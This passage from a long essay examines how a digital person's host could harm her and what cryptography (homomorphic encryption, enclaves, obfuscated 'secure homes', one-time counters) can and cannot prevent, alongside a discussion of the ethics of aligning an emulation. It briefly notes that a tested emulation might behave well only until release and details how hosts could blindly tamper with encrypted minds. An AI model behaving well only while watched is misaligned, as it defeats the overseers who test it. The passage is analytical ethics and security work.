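The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the republican point that a relationship can be extremely valuable as a whole without every part of it being valuable. Children's rights, for example, were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power, even though no law could remove that power completely without destroying family life. Similarly, a digital person's affection for her host would not be a reason to leave the host's powers as they are.

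Somebody who asks to be uploaded seems to choose dependence on a host, but the upload has made that choice only if she is the same person. Chomanski allows in a note that if people survive the procedure as themselves, they could arrange protection for their emulated lives beforehand. If they do not survive it, the upload is a new person who remembers signing the consent form but never agreed to anything.

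Even if the emulation is the same woman, her signature doesn't permit everything a host might want to do. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss what an emulation's consent would require. It has to be informed, and it has to last, which it may not if her psychology changes drastically. Treatment that would normally harm her and mainly benefits others also requires stronger evidence of consent, just as donating a kidney to a stranger requires stronger evidence than a routine operation.

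A person being scanned can hardly know what it would be like to live through years alone in a single weekend. She may agree to live on one company's machines without agreeing to whoever buys the company. If someone later copies her, the copy will also remember signing, though she may have agreed to only one continued life. Her alternative was death, and although her consent still has some worth, since people agree to emergency surgery in the same position, the clinic is very like the owner of the rope, who could ask almost any price.

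Republicans would not be satisfied even by perfect consent. Pettit holds that another person's control can reduce someone's freedom even if she welcomes it, so a woman who freely moves in with a master still has a master. Being able to leave or change the terms later, as Andrea can, would help her more than her consent does. But a host that can pause a digital person as soon as she objects can take that ability away.

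### When the host thinks it has a good reason

Some hosts would use their powers and believe they were right to. In Bradley and Saad's main example, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It wants her to be useful and safe, which involves giving her goals that fit human values, a process AI researchers call alignment. One stage of this process lasts just under two years for OpenMind and about ten million years for Emma.

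Bradley and Saad find ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs her. They think a developer would have to avoid or justify each one, though they do not predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten. Several of these wrongs concern the powers to copy, delete, deceive and edit.

OpenMind makes some copies of Emma that exist just long enough to solve part of a problem, and others to test how copies behave together. Bradley and Saad regard creating them as a wrong in itself, because OpenMind can foresee that the process will harm them, mainly for other people's benefit. OpenMind also deletes many of them. Bradley and Saad argue that self-defence is a poor excuse for this, because some copies were too confused to threaten anybody and OpenMind created whatever danger the others posed.

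Backups might make deletion less serious. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", in which someone loses only the memories formed since her last backup. But this helps only if somebody restores her. Bradley and Saad object that saving more versions of Emma would reduce wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation, and that OpenMind would still have to decide what to do with the backups in the end.

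OpenMind often tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped into the real world. It has a reason to, since an emulation that knew it was being tested might behave well only until its release. Still, Bradley and Saad argue that one can object to deceiving someone on this scale, mostly for the benefit of others, without thinking that all lying is wrong.

The company also changes what Emma thinks. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief, which Bradley and Saad call brainwashing. It makes her averse to reflecting on her own values and rolls back abilities that develop too quickly. Bradley and Saad call the limits on her abilities stunting, and they doubt that letting her develop freely later would undo the wrong.

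Most of the ten wrongs require OpenMind to do something to Emma. Confinement is different because the security measures limit her freedom even when she is not trying to get out. Bradley and Saad come close to the republican view here, but they take no position on whether one deeper wrong explains all ten.

In response to the idea that OpenMind could compensate Emma with pleasure, Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not justify punching her in the nose. Pleasure given to the finished Emma would also not benefit the versions OpenMind had deleted.

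OpenMind might instead try to make Emma want the treatment. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a conscious spacecraft, Sun Probe, whose designers give it a deep desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. Bradley and Saad doubt that even this would be acceptable. They also point out that OpenMind would have to shape Emma's values over a long training process, which would begin before she could agree to it, whereas Sun Probe's designers install its values from the start.

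Bradley and Saad think the argument still has force if Emma has only a 1% chance of having interests comparable to a human's, because so many copies of her go through so many years of experience. They also apply it to advanced successors of today's AI models. If those systems merit moral consideration, aligning them would plausibly also involve destroying, deceiving, brainwashing, confining and stunting them. Whether they do merit it is very uncertain, but Bradley and Saad argue that a probability too large to neglect is enough to require a justification.

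OpenMind's reasons count against taking a host's powers away. If Emma did have dangerous goals, OpenMind would discover and correct them mainly by reading, testing and editing her, so encryption that protected her from the company could leave other people less safe. Bradley and Saad would delay creating such minds until developers can resolve these ethical problems.

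## How could a mind run on a machine whose owner cannot read it?

Computer scientists encountered the problem of a hostile host in the 1990s, with programs much simpler than a mind. They expected people to use "mobile agents", small programs that would travel between servers running errands. An agent looking for a cheap flight might visit several airlines' computers, carrying its owner's maximum price and a key for signing the purchase. An airline that looked inside the agent could read the maximum price and charge exactly that. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, pointed out that a malicious server has access to an agent's complete internal state, so the agent cannot keep a cryptographic key secret. He thought the integrity of the computation, meaning that the server runs the program correctly, was perhaps even more important than its privacy. Most researchers were working on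 the opposite problem, protecting servers from agents.

Many of them believed that only tamper-resistant hardware could keep such a program private. A software alternative was to let the host compute with "encrypted functions". Suppose the agent's rule is 3x + 5, and its owner wants to hide the 3 and the 5. With a suitable cipher, the host can multiply the encrypted 3 by its own x, add the encrypted 5 and send back the result, which only the owner can decrypt. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out that this approach works only if nobody but the program's originator learns the result. It argues that if the host is to receive any output, security requires at least a little trust in a third party.

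That limitation matters more to a digital person than to somebody using an agent to buy a flight. The agent's owner can wait at a home computer with the key. A digital person is the program, so she has no other computer to go back to, and she will want to talk to the people around her, perhaps including her host. Somebody or something has to hold the key to her state. It could be a person she trusts, the processor she runs on, or her own program.

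### A key kept outside the machine

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos raised the possibility in 1978 in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*. They argued that computers seemed limited to storing and retrieving encrypted data only because of the ciphers people had chosen, and that other ciphers might allow more. The cryptographer Craig Gentry constructed the first FHE scheme in 2009, as *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) recounts.

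Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, define a homomorphic scheme by four procedures, which generate the keys, encrypt data, evaluate a function on encrypted data, and decrypt the result. The scheme is correct if

$$\text{Dec}(\text{Eval}_f(\text{Enc}(x))) = f(x)$$

Computing on the encrypted x and then decrypting gives the same answer as computing on x itself. Decryption requires the secret key, but the computation does not, so the host can run it.

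The charge of the neuron from the first section should go from 8 to 12, but encrypting it by adding a key of 77 failed because the leak also shrank the key. A slightly more complex cipher avoids this. Suppose the woman's brother holds the key, which is the number 10,007. To encrypt a number below 100, he adds a small random multiple of 100, called noise, and a random multiple of 10,007. To decrypt, he divides by 10,007 and keeps the remainder, then divides that remainder by 100 and keeps the new remainder.

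1. **Encrypt.** The brother turns the charge of 8 into 5 × 10,007 + 200 + 8 = 50,243. He turns the combined signals, worth 6, into 3 × 10,007 + 100 + 6 = 30,127.
2. **Compute.** The cloud company has to keep three-quarters of the charge and add the signals. It works in quarters to avoid fractions, so it takes three times the charge plus four times the signals: 3 × 50,243 + 4 × 30,127 = 271,237.
3. **Return.** The company sends 271,237 to the brother. It has never seen the 8, the 6 or the answer.
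4. **Decrypt.** Dividing 271,237 by 10,007 leaves 1,048, and dividing that by 100 leaves 48. Forty-eight quarters make 12, which is correct.

Without the noise, anyone who collected a few encrypted zeros could find the key, because they would all be multiples of 10,007. But the noise grows as the machine computes. If the company multiplied 50,243 by 30,127, the brother should get 8 × 6 = 48, but he would get 34. The noisy values, 208 and 106, multiply to 22,048, which is bigger than the key, so dividing by the key leaves the wrong remainder. Real schemes use far larger numbers, which only delays the problem. They solve it with bootstrapping, in which the machine uses an encrypted copy of the key to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a fresh encryption of the same number with less noise. A digital person would need bootstrapping repeatedly for as long as she ran.

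The machine also has to compute whether the neuron fires without being able to read the result. It can compute an encrypted s, which is 1 if the charge has passed the threshold and 0 if it has not, and then multiply the charge by 1 − s, which resets the charge only if the neuron fired. An ordinary host might save work by skipping neurons that receive no signals, but a host working under encryption has to update every neuron because it cannot detect which ones those are.

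*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents a similar system for a language model, which writes text one piece (or token) at a time and uses each token as input for the next step. The server selects each token under encryption and writes it back into the encrypted state. It processes every candidate token each time, so it never learns which one it selected. In the closest earlier systems, the key holder had to decrypt and re-encrypt something at every step, which by the paper's measurements would mean staying online for 4.72 hours to produce 16 tokens. In the new system, the key holder sends one encrypted prompt and can go offline until the text is finished. An emulation's state feeds back into itself in a similar way, so the woman's brother would not have to stay online for her to think.

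She could not speak to anybody without her brother, though, because her words would leave the machine encrypted and only he could decrypt them. Hearing would be easier, since many FHE schemes have a public key with which anyone can encrypt a message. The company might therefore be able to send her whatever it liked, but only her brother could read her answer. If he died without passing on the key, she might go on thinking with nobody able to hear her. If he sold it to the company, she would again have an ordinary host that could read her. He would also be a danger, since he would need only a copy of her encrypted state and a computer to become her host.

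She cannot solve this by memorising the key. Her memory of it would be part of her encrypted state, so anything she decrypted in her head would still be encrypted to everyone outside.

Several people could share the key instead. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a scheme for adapting an AI model to data that several parties want to keep private, decryption takes a quorum of participants who each contribute a share. One corrupt brother could then do little by himself. But *HE-OFT* also describes how a malicious server can fool honest key holders into decrypting a piece of the model by sending it in place of the answer they asked for. In a small case, one unchecked request is enough to leak the whole protected part. The cloud company could similarly send the brother one of the woman's encrypted memories, labelled as her speech. If he decrypted it and read it out over a line the company could hear, the company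 would have the memory.

One remedy in *HE-OFT* is a checker that repeats the server's calculation and compares the two encrypted results bit for bit. For a digital person, this would mean running her twice. The other is a mathematical proof that the server evaluated the right function. Such a proof would also help with a more serious weakness of FHE.

### Why hiding a state does not protect it

A host that can compute on an encrypted number can also change it. Cryptographers call this malleability. *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System* (2024) defines it as the ability to do arithmetic on encrypted data without the keys, and uses it to falsify the encrypted signals of a remote-control system. Cheon and Jang call the malleability of FHE "inherent", and the toy cipher shows why. If the company adds 5 to 50,243, the brother will decrypt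 the charge as 13 instead of 8. The company has then pushed the neuron over its threshold of 10 without learning the original charge.

To do this to a mind on purpose, the host has to know which encrypted numbers to change. FHE does not hide that, because the host runs the emulation and so knows where each number is stored and which numbers it combines at each step. Kanpak and Unat's server, for example, holds the language model's weights unencrypted and follows a sequence of operations that depends only on public information. If the woman's wiring diagram were public in the same way, the host could use ordinary neuroscience to find the neurons that carry pain signals from her skin, and add to their charge at every step. If a mind running under encryption can feel anything, she would be in agony even though the host could not see her reaction, so FHE alone does not prevent torture.

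A host can also tamper precisely with a computation it cannot read. Cheon and Jang showed this by breaking schemes meant to catch a cheating server. In one, a client who wants to know f(m) hides two copies of m among secret test values, for example as (v₁, m, m, v₂). The client already knows f(v₁) and f(v₂), and accepts the result if those come back correct and the two answers for m match. The server cannot see which positions hold the tests, so it seems unable to forge an answer without corrupting a test result.

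But the server can look for repeated values under encryption. This gives it an encrypted list, (0, 1, 1, 0), that marks the two copies of m. It then computes both the honest function f and a false one, g, on all four values. Multiplying the false results by that list, position by position, turns the ones for the tests into zeros. Multiplying the honest results by the opposite list, (1, 0, 0, 1), removes the ones for m. When the server adds what is left, it has an encrypted version of

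$$(f(v_1),\ g(m),\ g(m),\ f(v_2))$$

The client receives correct answers to the tests and two matching copies of a forgery. Cheon and Jang's attack on this scheme always succeeds, and their attack on another scheme succeeds about 70% of the time under that scheme's recommended settings. The server can use the positions of the tests without ever learning them.

A host could use the same trick on a digital person by running software under encryption that increased her pain whenever she began to feel calm, without learning whether she ever felt calm. FHE would not prevent this, but somebody would have to know what calm looks like in her brain to write the software, so early hosts probably couldn't do it.

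People usually protect data from tampering with a digital signature, which stops matching if anyone changes the data. Cheon and Jang explain that signatures conflict with the purpose of FHE. The host has to change the woman's state at every step, so a signature on her current state would not cover the next one. The host would instead have to prove that it had made only the right change. General methods for such proofs exist, but Cheon and Jang call them highly inefficient for FHE, largely because of operations such as bootstrapping. The schemes they broke were attempts to provide this proof with less computation.

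The timing of the check matters too. Suppose the brother verifies a proof every Sunday. If the company starts torturing his sister on a Monday, he will find out six days later. He can reject her current state and have her continue from the previous Sunday's, but she will still have been tortured. To prevent torture, the check has to come before each step, and a state that fails it must be impossible to run.

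Even a well-meaning host could hurt her by accident. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes experiments in which a hardware fault that flipped a single bit during an encrypted calculation could produce a wrong answer that the server could not detect. An ordinary computer can often flag an abnormal value, such as a neuron with a charge of ten million. Encrypted numbers all look random, so the company's engineers would see nothing wrong.

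### A key kept in the processor

An enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps a program's memory unreadable to the machine's operator. The processor decrypts the program's data only inside the enclave, and the key never appears outside it in readable form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, specifies that an enclave should prevent even the operating system from reading its memory and should block the tools engineers normally use to watch or interrupt a program. The guide is about protecting AI models and the data people send to them, but the same hardware could run an emulation.

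The woman also needs some assurance that she is in a real enclave running the right program, and not in an ordinary computer that imitates one. Attestation is supposed to provide it. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe the procedure for an encrypted AI model. Applied to her, it would go like this:

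1. The cloud company starts an enclave that contains the emulation program. The company has her encrypted snapshot but not the key.
2. The hardware computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each piece of software it has loaded. If anybody changes even one character of the program, its fingerprint changes.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a key of its own, which the processor's manufacturer vouches for.
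4. A verifier, perhaps one her brother has chosen, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the program she agreed to run on.
5. If they match, a key service locks her key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it over.
6. The enclave opens the key, decrypts her snapshot and starts her.

If she were already running in one enclave, she could do the verifying herself before moving to another.

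Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An emulator with a hidden command for exporting memories would pass every step if the verifier had approved its fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everybody involved to be able to inspect the source code. They also want proof that the running program came from that code, since whoever turns the source code into a working program could add hidden code. One solution is a build process that always gives an identical result, so independent parties can each build the program and compare the results.

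Enclaves have two large advantages over FHE. They protect a program from interference as well as from reading, so the host cannot raise a neuron's charge. They also use ordinary arithmetic on decrypted numbers, which avoids most of FHE's extra computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that homomorphic encryption is not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer enclaves to their cloud customers.

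A human emulation would probably be too big for one processor. Large AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators, and some, such as Nvidia's H100, can work as enclaves. If an accelerator lacks this feature, engineers can connect it to an enclave on the main processor, but data then travels between the two unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure. Their guide does not cover connections between multiple accelerators, all of which would also need protection if a digital person were spread over thousands of chips.

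Someone has to run the key service in step 5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. The most convenient is the cloud company's own service, but then the woman's protection depends on a policy setting on her host's computers. Anyone who took over the right administrator account could give themselves access with a small edit to that setting. Her brother could run the service on his own machine, where the company cannot change the settings. But he would have to build it securely and check attestations correctly, which are both difficult engineering jobs, and the enclave would have to reach his machine over the internet whenever it needed the key.

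The strictest option is to create the key inside the enclave and never let it out, so that not even her brother has it. This would protect the woman very well against theft. But some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in working memory and the enclave would have to stay on. A power cut could then kill her by making every snapshot encrypted with that key permanently unreadable.

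Wherever the key service is, everything depends on the signature in step 3, so the trust that she no longer has to place in the operator moves to the chip's maker. If the maker kept a copy of the signing key, or a thief stole one, somebody could sign a report for an enclave that did not exist, and the verifier would approve sending her key to it. The prototype that Bartock and colleagues built relies on one manufacturer several times over. Intel supplies the enclave technology in the processor, an Intel service judges the attestation report, and Intel's software passes on the key. (Knoll works for Intel, and the draft presents the prototype as only one possible design.)

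She might still gain from the exchange. A cloud administrator with full access can act alone. A chip maker does not normally have her encrypted state, so it would need to break into the cloud company's systems or work with someone there, and it would risk losing its other customers if anyone found out. But the chip maker is one more party that could misuse its position, and she probably cannot inspect its chips.

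### A key hidden inside the program

Yee's mobile agents could not keep a key secret because the host could read it. Obfuscation would prevent this by rewriting a program so that it still works but hides its inner workings, including any key inside it. Christiano's proposal in *Secure homes for digital people* depends on obfuscation. Cryptographers have proved that perfect obfuscation of every program is impossible, so he relies on a weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that do exactly the same thing.

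As before, a rule C turns the woman's current state S[t] and the latest input into her next state and some output. Christiano puts this rule inside an obfuscated program, C′, which he calls the controller. The controller also contains a secret key, sk. Between steps, the host stores only an encrypted and signed version of her state, S′[t]. To run her for one step, the host gives the controller S′[t] and an input, and the controller does the following:

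1. It checks that S′[t] carries a valid signature made with sk.
2. It decrypts S′[t] with sk to get S[t].
3. It applies C to S[t] and the input, which gives S[t+1] and the output.
4. It encrypts and signs S[t+1], which gives S′[t+1].
5. It passes S′[t+1] and the output to the host.

The host then feeds S′[t+1] back in with the next input, and repeats this at each step. The woman's readable state exists only inside an obfuscated calculation. Her output is unencrypted, so unlike someone running under FHE, she can talk to anybody without a key holder to decrypt her words.

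In the same neuron example, the signature lets the controller detect a change to the charge. Suppose the controller encrypts the charge of 8 by adding 77, which gives 85. To make a toy signature, it multiplies 85 by 13, adds 50 and takes the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 88. Only the controller knows the 77, the 13 and the 50. The host stores the pair (85, 88). If the host subtracts 6 from the first number to lower the charge to 2 and keep the neuron from firing, it needs the signature for 79. That signature is 10, but the host does not know this. If it submits (79, 88), step 1 fails and the controller stops.

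If the host submits the untouched pair, the neuron reaches 12, fires and resets to 0, and the controller returns (77, 81). A real cipher would scramble each new state differently, so comparing 85 with 77 would reveal nothing, and a real signature would be practically impossible to guess.

Under FHE, the host could change an encrypted number and keep running the woman from the altered state. Here an altered state will not run, because only the controller can compute her next state, and it accepts only states it has signed. The host cannot replace C with a crueller rule, because C is inside the controller too. The host could write its own controller, but without sk that controller could not decrypt her.

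Christiano does not prove that the scheme is secure. He leaves the analysis to the reader as "an easy exercise", while warning that such confidence is often misplaced and especially hazardous in cryptography. The obfuscation he relies on does not automatically hide every secret in every program, so someone would have to show that it hides this one.

Even a perfect controller would leave the host one way to torture her. The controller checks the signature on her state, but it accepts any input the host provides. If C passed that input straight to her nerves, the host could send her the signals of a burning hand, and the controller would compute her agony and sign the result.

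Christiano's answer is the secure home, a private virtual environment obfuscated together with its occupant. C then describes the woman and her home as one system. Outside input reaches the home first, where she decides what happens to it. If the company sends her a deafening noise, she might find only a note on the doormat about an incoming sound. When people write to her, she can choose whether to hear them and whether the home gives them a face and a voice. She can visit virtual worlds on other people's servers, but she limits what those worlds can make her feel and can quickly retreat.

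The home would also give her powers over herself that a host would otherwise have. She could pause for as long as she liked, or permanently, and nobody else could directly tamper with her simulated body. She could use the home's computers and private storage to hold encrypted conversations and check other people's signatures. Christiano thinks a home could use terabytes of memory and a great deal of computing power before it became expensive compared with running her.

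She would still depend on the outside world for hardware. Christiano suggests that the home could negotiate for computing resources and pause her if they were unavailable. His scheme does not stop a host from copying her, restoring an earlier signed state or switching her off, although he proposes additions that might guarantee her a single timeline.

Because obfuscation is so slow, Christiano doubts that anyone will be able to apply it to a whole person and her home. He suggests using FHE for most of the calculation and a small obfuscated controller to verify and decrypt the results. This would solve two of FHE's problems. The key would be inside the controller, so no brother would have to look after it, and the controller would reject anything the host had tampered with.

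But the version that needs less computation seems to make blind torture possible again, a weakness Christiano does not discuss. If the host does the brain's arithmetic itself under FHE, it can take the woman's encrypted state, add pain, and keep running her without the controller for as long as it likes. The controller would never accept or decrypt the result, so the host would learn nothing and could not use her for work, but that would not deter a host that only wanted to hurt her. This is impossible in the fully obfuscated version, because she cannot run for even one step without the controller. An enclave also prevents it, provided that all the arithmetic happens inside the enclave and she has a home there to filter her input.

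Christiano's 2021 estimates of the slowdown are guesses. He put the slowdown from indistinguishability obfuscation at around ten billion times, so one second of the woman's life would take over 300 years to run. He guessed that FHE might eventually slow a program down by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For the whole scheme, he would not have been surprised by a factor of two, but also found 10 or 10,000 plausible. In October 2026, Kanpak and Unat reported that an encrypted GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, took 544 seconds per token on one H100. An ordinary laptop can produce such a token in well under a second without encryption, so FHE is still far from Christiano's guess.

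### Who has her before the encryption starts?

All of these methods start with a mind that somebody could read. To build the secure home, someone has to obfuscate the woman's unencrypted state, and Christiano's last step is to distribute the result and "hopefully destroy any unprotected copies". Whoever does this work is her host until it is finished, and so is the technician who encrypts her first snapshot for an enclave or for FHE.

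AI models pose a similar problem because they normally exist in readable form when training ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either securing the computers that finish the model and destroying the readable copy immediately afterwards, or training the model inside an enclave from the start. A clinic could likewise send the images of a brain straight from the microscope into an enclave, which would build the emulation and encrypt it before anyone saw it. With today's methods, though, the people who proofread the wiring diagram would have to see at least parts of her brain.

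## Which powers does the host keep after encryption?

No design stops the host from pausing or deleting a digital person. Which other powers the host keeps depends on the design. The table below assumes that each design works as intended, that the enclave's maker is honest, and that nobody has an unencrypted copy of her. The last column adds a guarantee, called a single timeline, that nobody can duplicate her or return her to an earlier state without her permission.

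| Host's power | FHE alone | Enclave | Obfuscated home | Obfuscated home with a single timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Copying | Kept | Only if the key service allows it | Kept | Exact repeats only |
| Setting speed, including pausing | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Rewinding | Kept | Kept, unless a counter prevents it | Kept | Exact repeats only |
| Editing | Kept, but blind | Gone | Gone | Gone |
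| Controlling what she senses | Kept | Kept, unless she has a home inside | Can only mislead her or cut her off | Can only mislead her or cut her off |
| Deleting | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Cryptography cannot improve the bottom row, because encryption can prevent the host from carrying out certain calculations but can't force it to carry out any. Running a mind takes electricity and a working machine, and a program cannot make anyone supply them.

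The host keeps control of her speed for the same reason, though a home makes this less dangerous. If an administrator leaves her running too fast over a weekend, she no longer has to spend years alone, because she can tell the home to pause her until a message signed by her brother arrives. If the host never delivers one, she stays paused and experiences nothing.

The two right-hand columns describe a home that is obfuscated throughout, because a home that leaves most of the calculation to FHE uses less computation but is as open to blind editing as FHE alone.

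The enclave protects her nearly as well as the home does, except against rewinding. When the power goes off, she survives only as an encrypted snapshot on the host's disk, and the host may have kept several. The enclave can decrypt last month's snapshot as easily as last night's. *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2015) explains that an attacker can run hardware without a memory of its own as often as he likes, as if he had reset it each time. To prevent rewinding, the enclave needs a counter that survives a power cut and that the host cannot turn back.

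A commenter in the discussion of *Secure homes for digital people* suggested a simpler chip. The manufacturer would load a mind into it and then blow a fuse so that nothing outside could write to the mind's memory. That would prevent editing, but anyone who could still read the memory could copy the person onto ordinary hardware and run her there without the fuse's protection. The chip could ask for her consent before each read, but it is unclear how she would check that the copy was going to another secure chip.

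### Why a program cannot tell that it has been rewound

Suppose a digital person tries to catch her host rewinding her by writing a number in a diary every morning. The diary, like the rest of her home, is part of her state, so when the host restores Monday's snapshot, it restores Monday's diary too. She then writes Tuesday's number again without knowing that she has already written it. Any other record that she or her program keeps inside the state will fail in the same way.

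The signature on her state doesn't stop the host from rewinding her. It proves that the controller (the obfuscated program that runs her) produced the state, which is also true of Monday's state. The host can therefore restore Monday's state, send her a different message, and get a new, valid state for Tuesday. Christiano concludes that on classical (non-quantum) computers, "there is no possible way" to stop an attacker from running many valid histories.

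Cryptographers had met this obstacle in a different setting. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs*, proposed programs that a user could run only once, on an input of his choice. Such a program could serve as a digital coin. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) explains that nobody could spend the coin twice, because nobody could run the program twice. Software alone can't enforce this, since the user can copy the program before running it, so something outside the program has to record the run.

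### A trusted counter

The simplest of Christiano's three remedies is a small tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and a counter k. When somebody wants to send the woman an input x, the device signs the pair (x, k) and adds one to k. Her controller accepts an input only if it carries the device's signature and the right value of k.

Suppose she has reached step 500. A questioner poses as her brother in a message to her, the device signs it with the number 500, and she refuses to talk. He restores the snapshot from before the message and tries again, posing as her doctor. Her controller is back at step 500 and accepts only a signature with that number, but the device has already used 500 and will sign the new message only with 501, so the controller rejects it.

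She can still allow copies. Christiano would have her start each copy with the public key of a different counting device, preferably a key signed by the device's manufacturer, so that she knows the device is genuine. A trusted person could also do the device's job over the internet, but every new input would then require a round trip. She doesn't need any of this when she first moves into her home, because she can add it later, once there is a device she trusts.

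Her safety then depends on a device much simpler than an enclave. Goldwasser and colleagues give a good reason to prefer simple devices. A processor that decrypts every instruction uses its secret key at every step, and attackers can sometimes work out a chip's secrets from physical traces of its activity, such as how much power it draws. Once the key leaks, the defence fails completely. The counter does far less work, but it also uses a secret key for every input, and a host that learned that key could sign whatever it liked.

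### A hundred devices that each keep one secret

Goldwasser and colleagues' device avoids this problem because it does very little. It holds two secrets, gives the user whichever one he asks for, and never gives out the other. It never accesses the other secret, so its activity leaves no traces of that secret. Christiano's second remedy replaces the counter with many such devices. A trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number n, and the device's two secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1).

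To move the woman forward by one input, the host has to do the following:

1. It gives her controller the input, together with the serial numbers of 100 unused devices for the step after this one.
2. The controller puts all of this through a hash function, which turns it into a string of 100 zeros and ones, and sends the string back.
3. The host goes to the 100 devices that she is already expecting. If the string starts with 0, it takes secret 0 from the first device. If the next digit is 1, it takes secret 1 from the second device, and so on.
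4. The controller checks all 100 signatures and, if they are right, runs her.

An example with three devices shows why the host can't do this twice. Suppose a friendly greeting gives the string 011. The host takes secret 0 from the first device and secret 1 from the other two. It then rewinds her and tries a threat, which gives 110. It now needs secret 1 from the first device and secret 0 from the third, but it gave up both when it took the secrets for the greeting.

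With 100 devices, two random strings differ in about 50 places, and almost always in 35 to 65. A second run would therefore need about 50 secrets that no longer exist, and the lack of even one would stop it. The chance that two given inputs produce the same string is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30.

These figures are not Christiano's, and neither is a problem that they hide. A host that can compute the hash itself doesn't have to wait for luck. Before touching any device, it can prepare a huge number of possible inputs and look for any two that share a string. The same 100 secrets will then open both. With n inputs, the chance of finding such a pair is about

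$$1-e^{-n^2/2^{101}}$$

which reaches 39% at n = 2^50 and 86% at twice that. Since 2^50 is about 1.1 quadrillion, a computer that tried a billion inputs a second would get there in 13 days. Finding enough inputs to try is easy, because simply listing the next 100 devices in a different order changes the string. A real design would therefore need a longer string. With 256 devices per step, the search takes about 2^128 trials, or roughly 10^22 years on the same computer.

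The longer string makes an already awkward scheme even less practical. If the outside world reached her once a second, she would use up 22 million devices a day. If she received messages only once an hour, she would need about 6,000 a day, but she could not hold a conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues imagined that the devices would be as cheap and disposable as the radio tags in clothing. Fourteen years later, a cryptography blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022) reported that the hardware "does not actually exist" and described an attempt to use hardware already inside phones and cloud services instead.

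### A secret that nobody can copy

Christiano's third remedy might remove the need for a trusted manufacturer. A quantum computer can hold two values at once in a superposition, and measuring the superposition yields one value and destroys the other. Quantum information also resists copying. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) describes the resulting hope among cryptographers that, if somebody can put a program into a suitable quantum state, a user might be unable to copy it before running it.

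In Christiano's sketch, the host keeps a small quantum computer alongside the ordinary machine that runs the woman. The quantum computer holds 100 superpositions, which serve as secrets. Each combines two values for which a certain function gives the same result, and it is very hard for anyone to find both. The host can measure one of them, much as it could extract one secret from a device. Before each step, her controller has the quantum computer irreversibly turn these secrets into new ones and requires proof that it has done so. Without the old secrets, the old snapshot won't accept anything new.

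Christiano calls this "much sketchier ground" than his other ideas. He gives it at least 85% odds of working but says an expert would have to spend some time on the step that changes the secrets. It would fail against a host with a quantum computer large enough to run her whole home in superposition, because that host could undo the step. He expects such computers to exist eventually. Until then, the main drawback would be delay, since every message to her would have to wait for a quantum computer that might be in another building.

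Later research makes the general idea look more plausible, though it doesn't confirm his particular protocol. One example is work on one-shot signatures, which use a key that can sign exactly one message and then destroys itself. Cryptographers proposed a construction in 2020, but its security argument turned out to contain a fatal bug. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025) gave the first construction with a proof that doesn't depend on an idealised model, though it assumes a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation.

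*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) builds on such signatures to protect a program that has a memory. A user can run the program for a limited number of steps but can't split it into two versions or return it to an earlier state. To run it, he needs a quantum token, which barely grows as the number of steps rises. He can also pass the program to somebody else over an ordinary connection. The receiver makes a fresh token and sends its serial number, and the sender uses up his own token to approve it. A digital person could move to a new host this way, and the old host would lose the ability to run her any further just as the new one gained it.

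The paper's proof assumes that everyone can query a perfect black box, which real obfuscation can only imitate. The paper leaves constructions that work without one to future research.

### Repeats that no scheme forbids

Even with a single timeline, the host can run exactly the same day again. It can save the woman's state at step 500, along with the input and the signature that went with it. If it puts all three back into the controller, the controller's checks will pass and the step will run again. The host can also reuse the secrets from the 100 devices, and the quantum computer's answers if it has recorded them. It can replay the recording on a thousand machines at once.

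Cryptographers don't usually regard exact replay as a flaw. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) describes a game that a player can replay as often as he wants with the same moves, but that stops as soon as he tries a different one. Liu and colleagues likewise measure an attack by how many inputs and outputs the attacker effectively learns, rather than by how many times the program runs. The attacker learns nothing from an exact repeat, so repeats don't help someone hunting for a password.

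But a person may care about being run as well as about her privacy. Suppose the recording includes the worst day of her life. Repeating the same calculation plausibly repeats the suffering, though philosophers dispute this. If it does, the host can put her through that day a million more times. An enclave with a counter could prevent this, because the calculation runs inside the chip, which can reject an old snapshot whatever is supplied with it. The secure home lacks this protection because the calculation runs on the host's own machine.

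### A public record in place of a device

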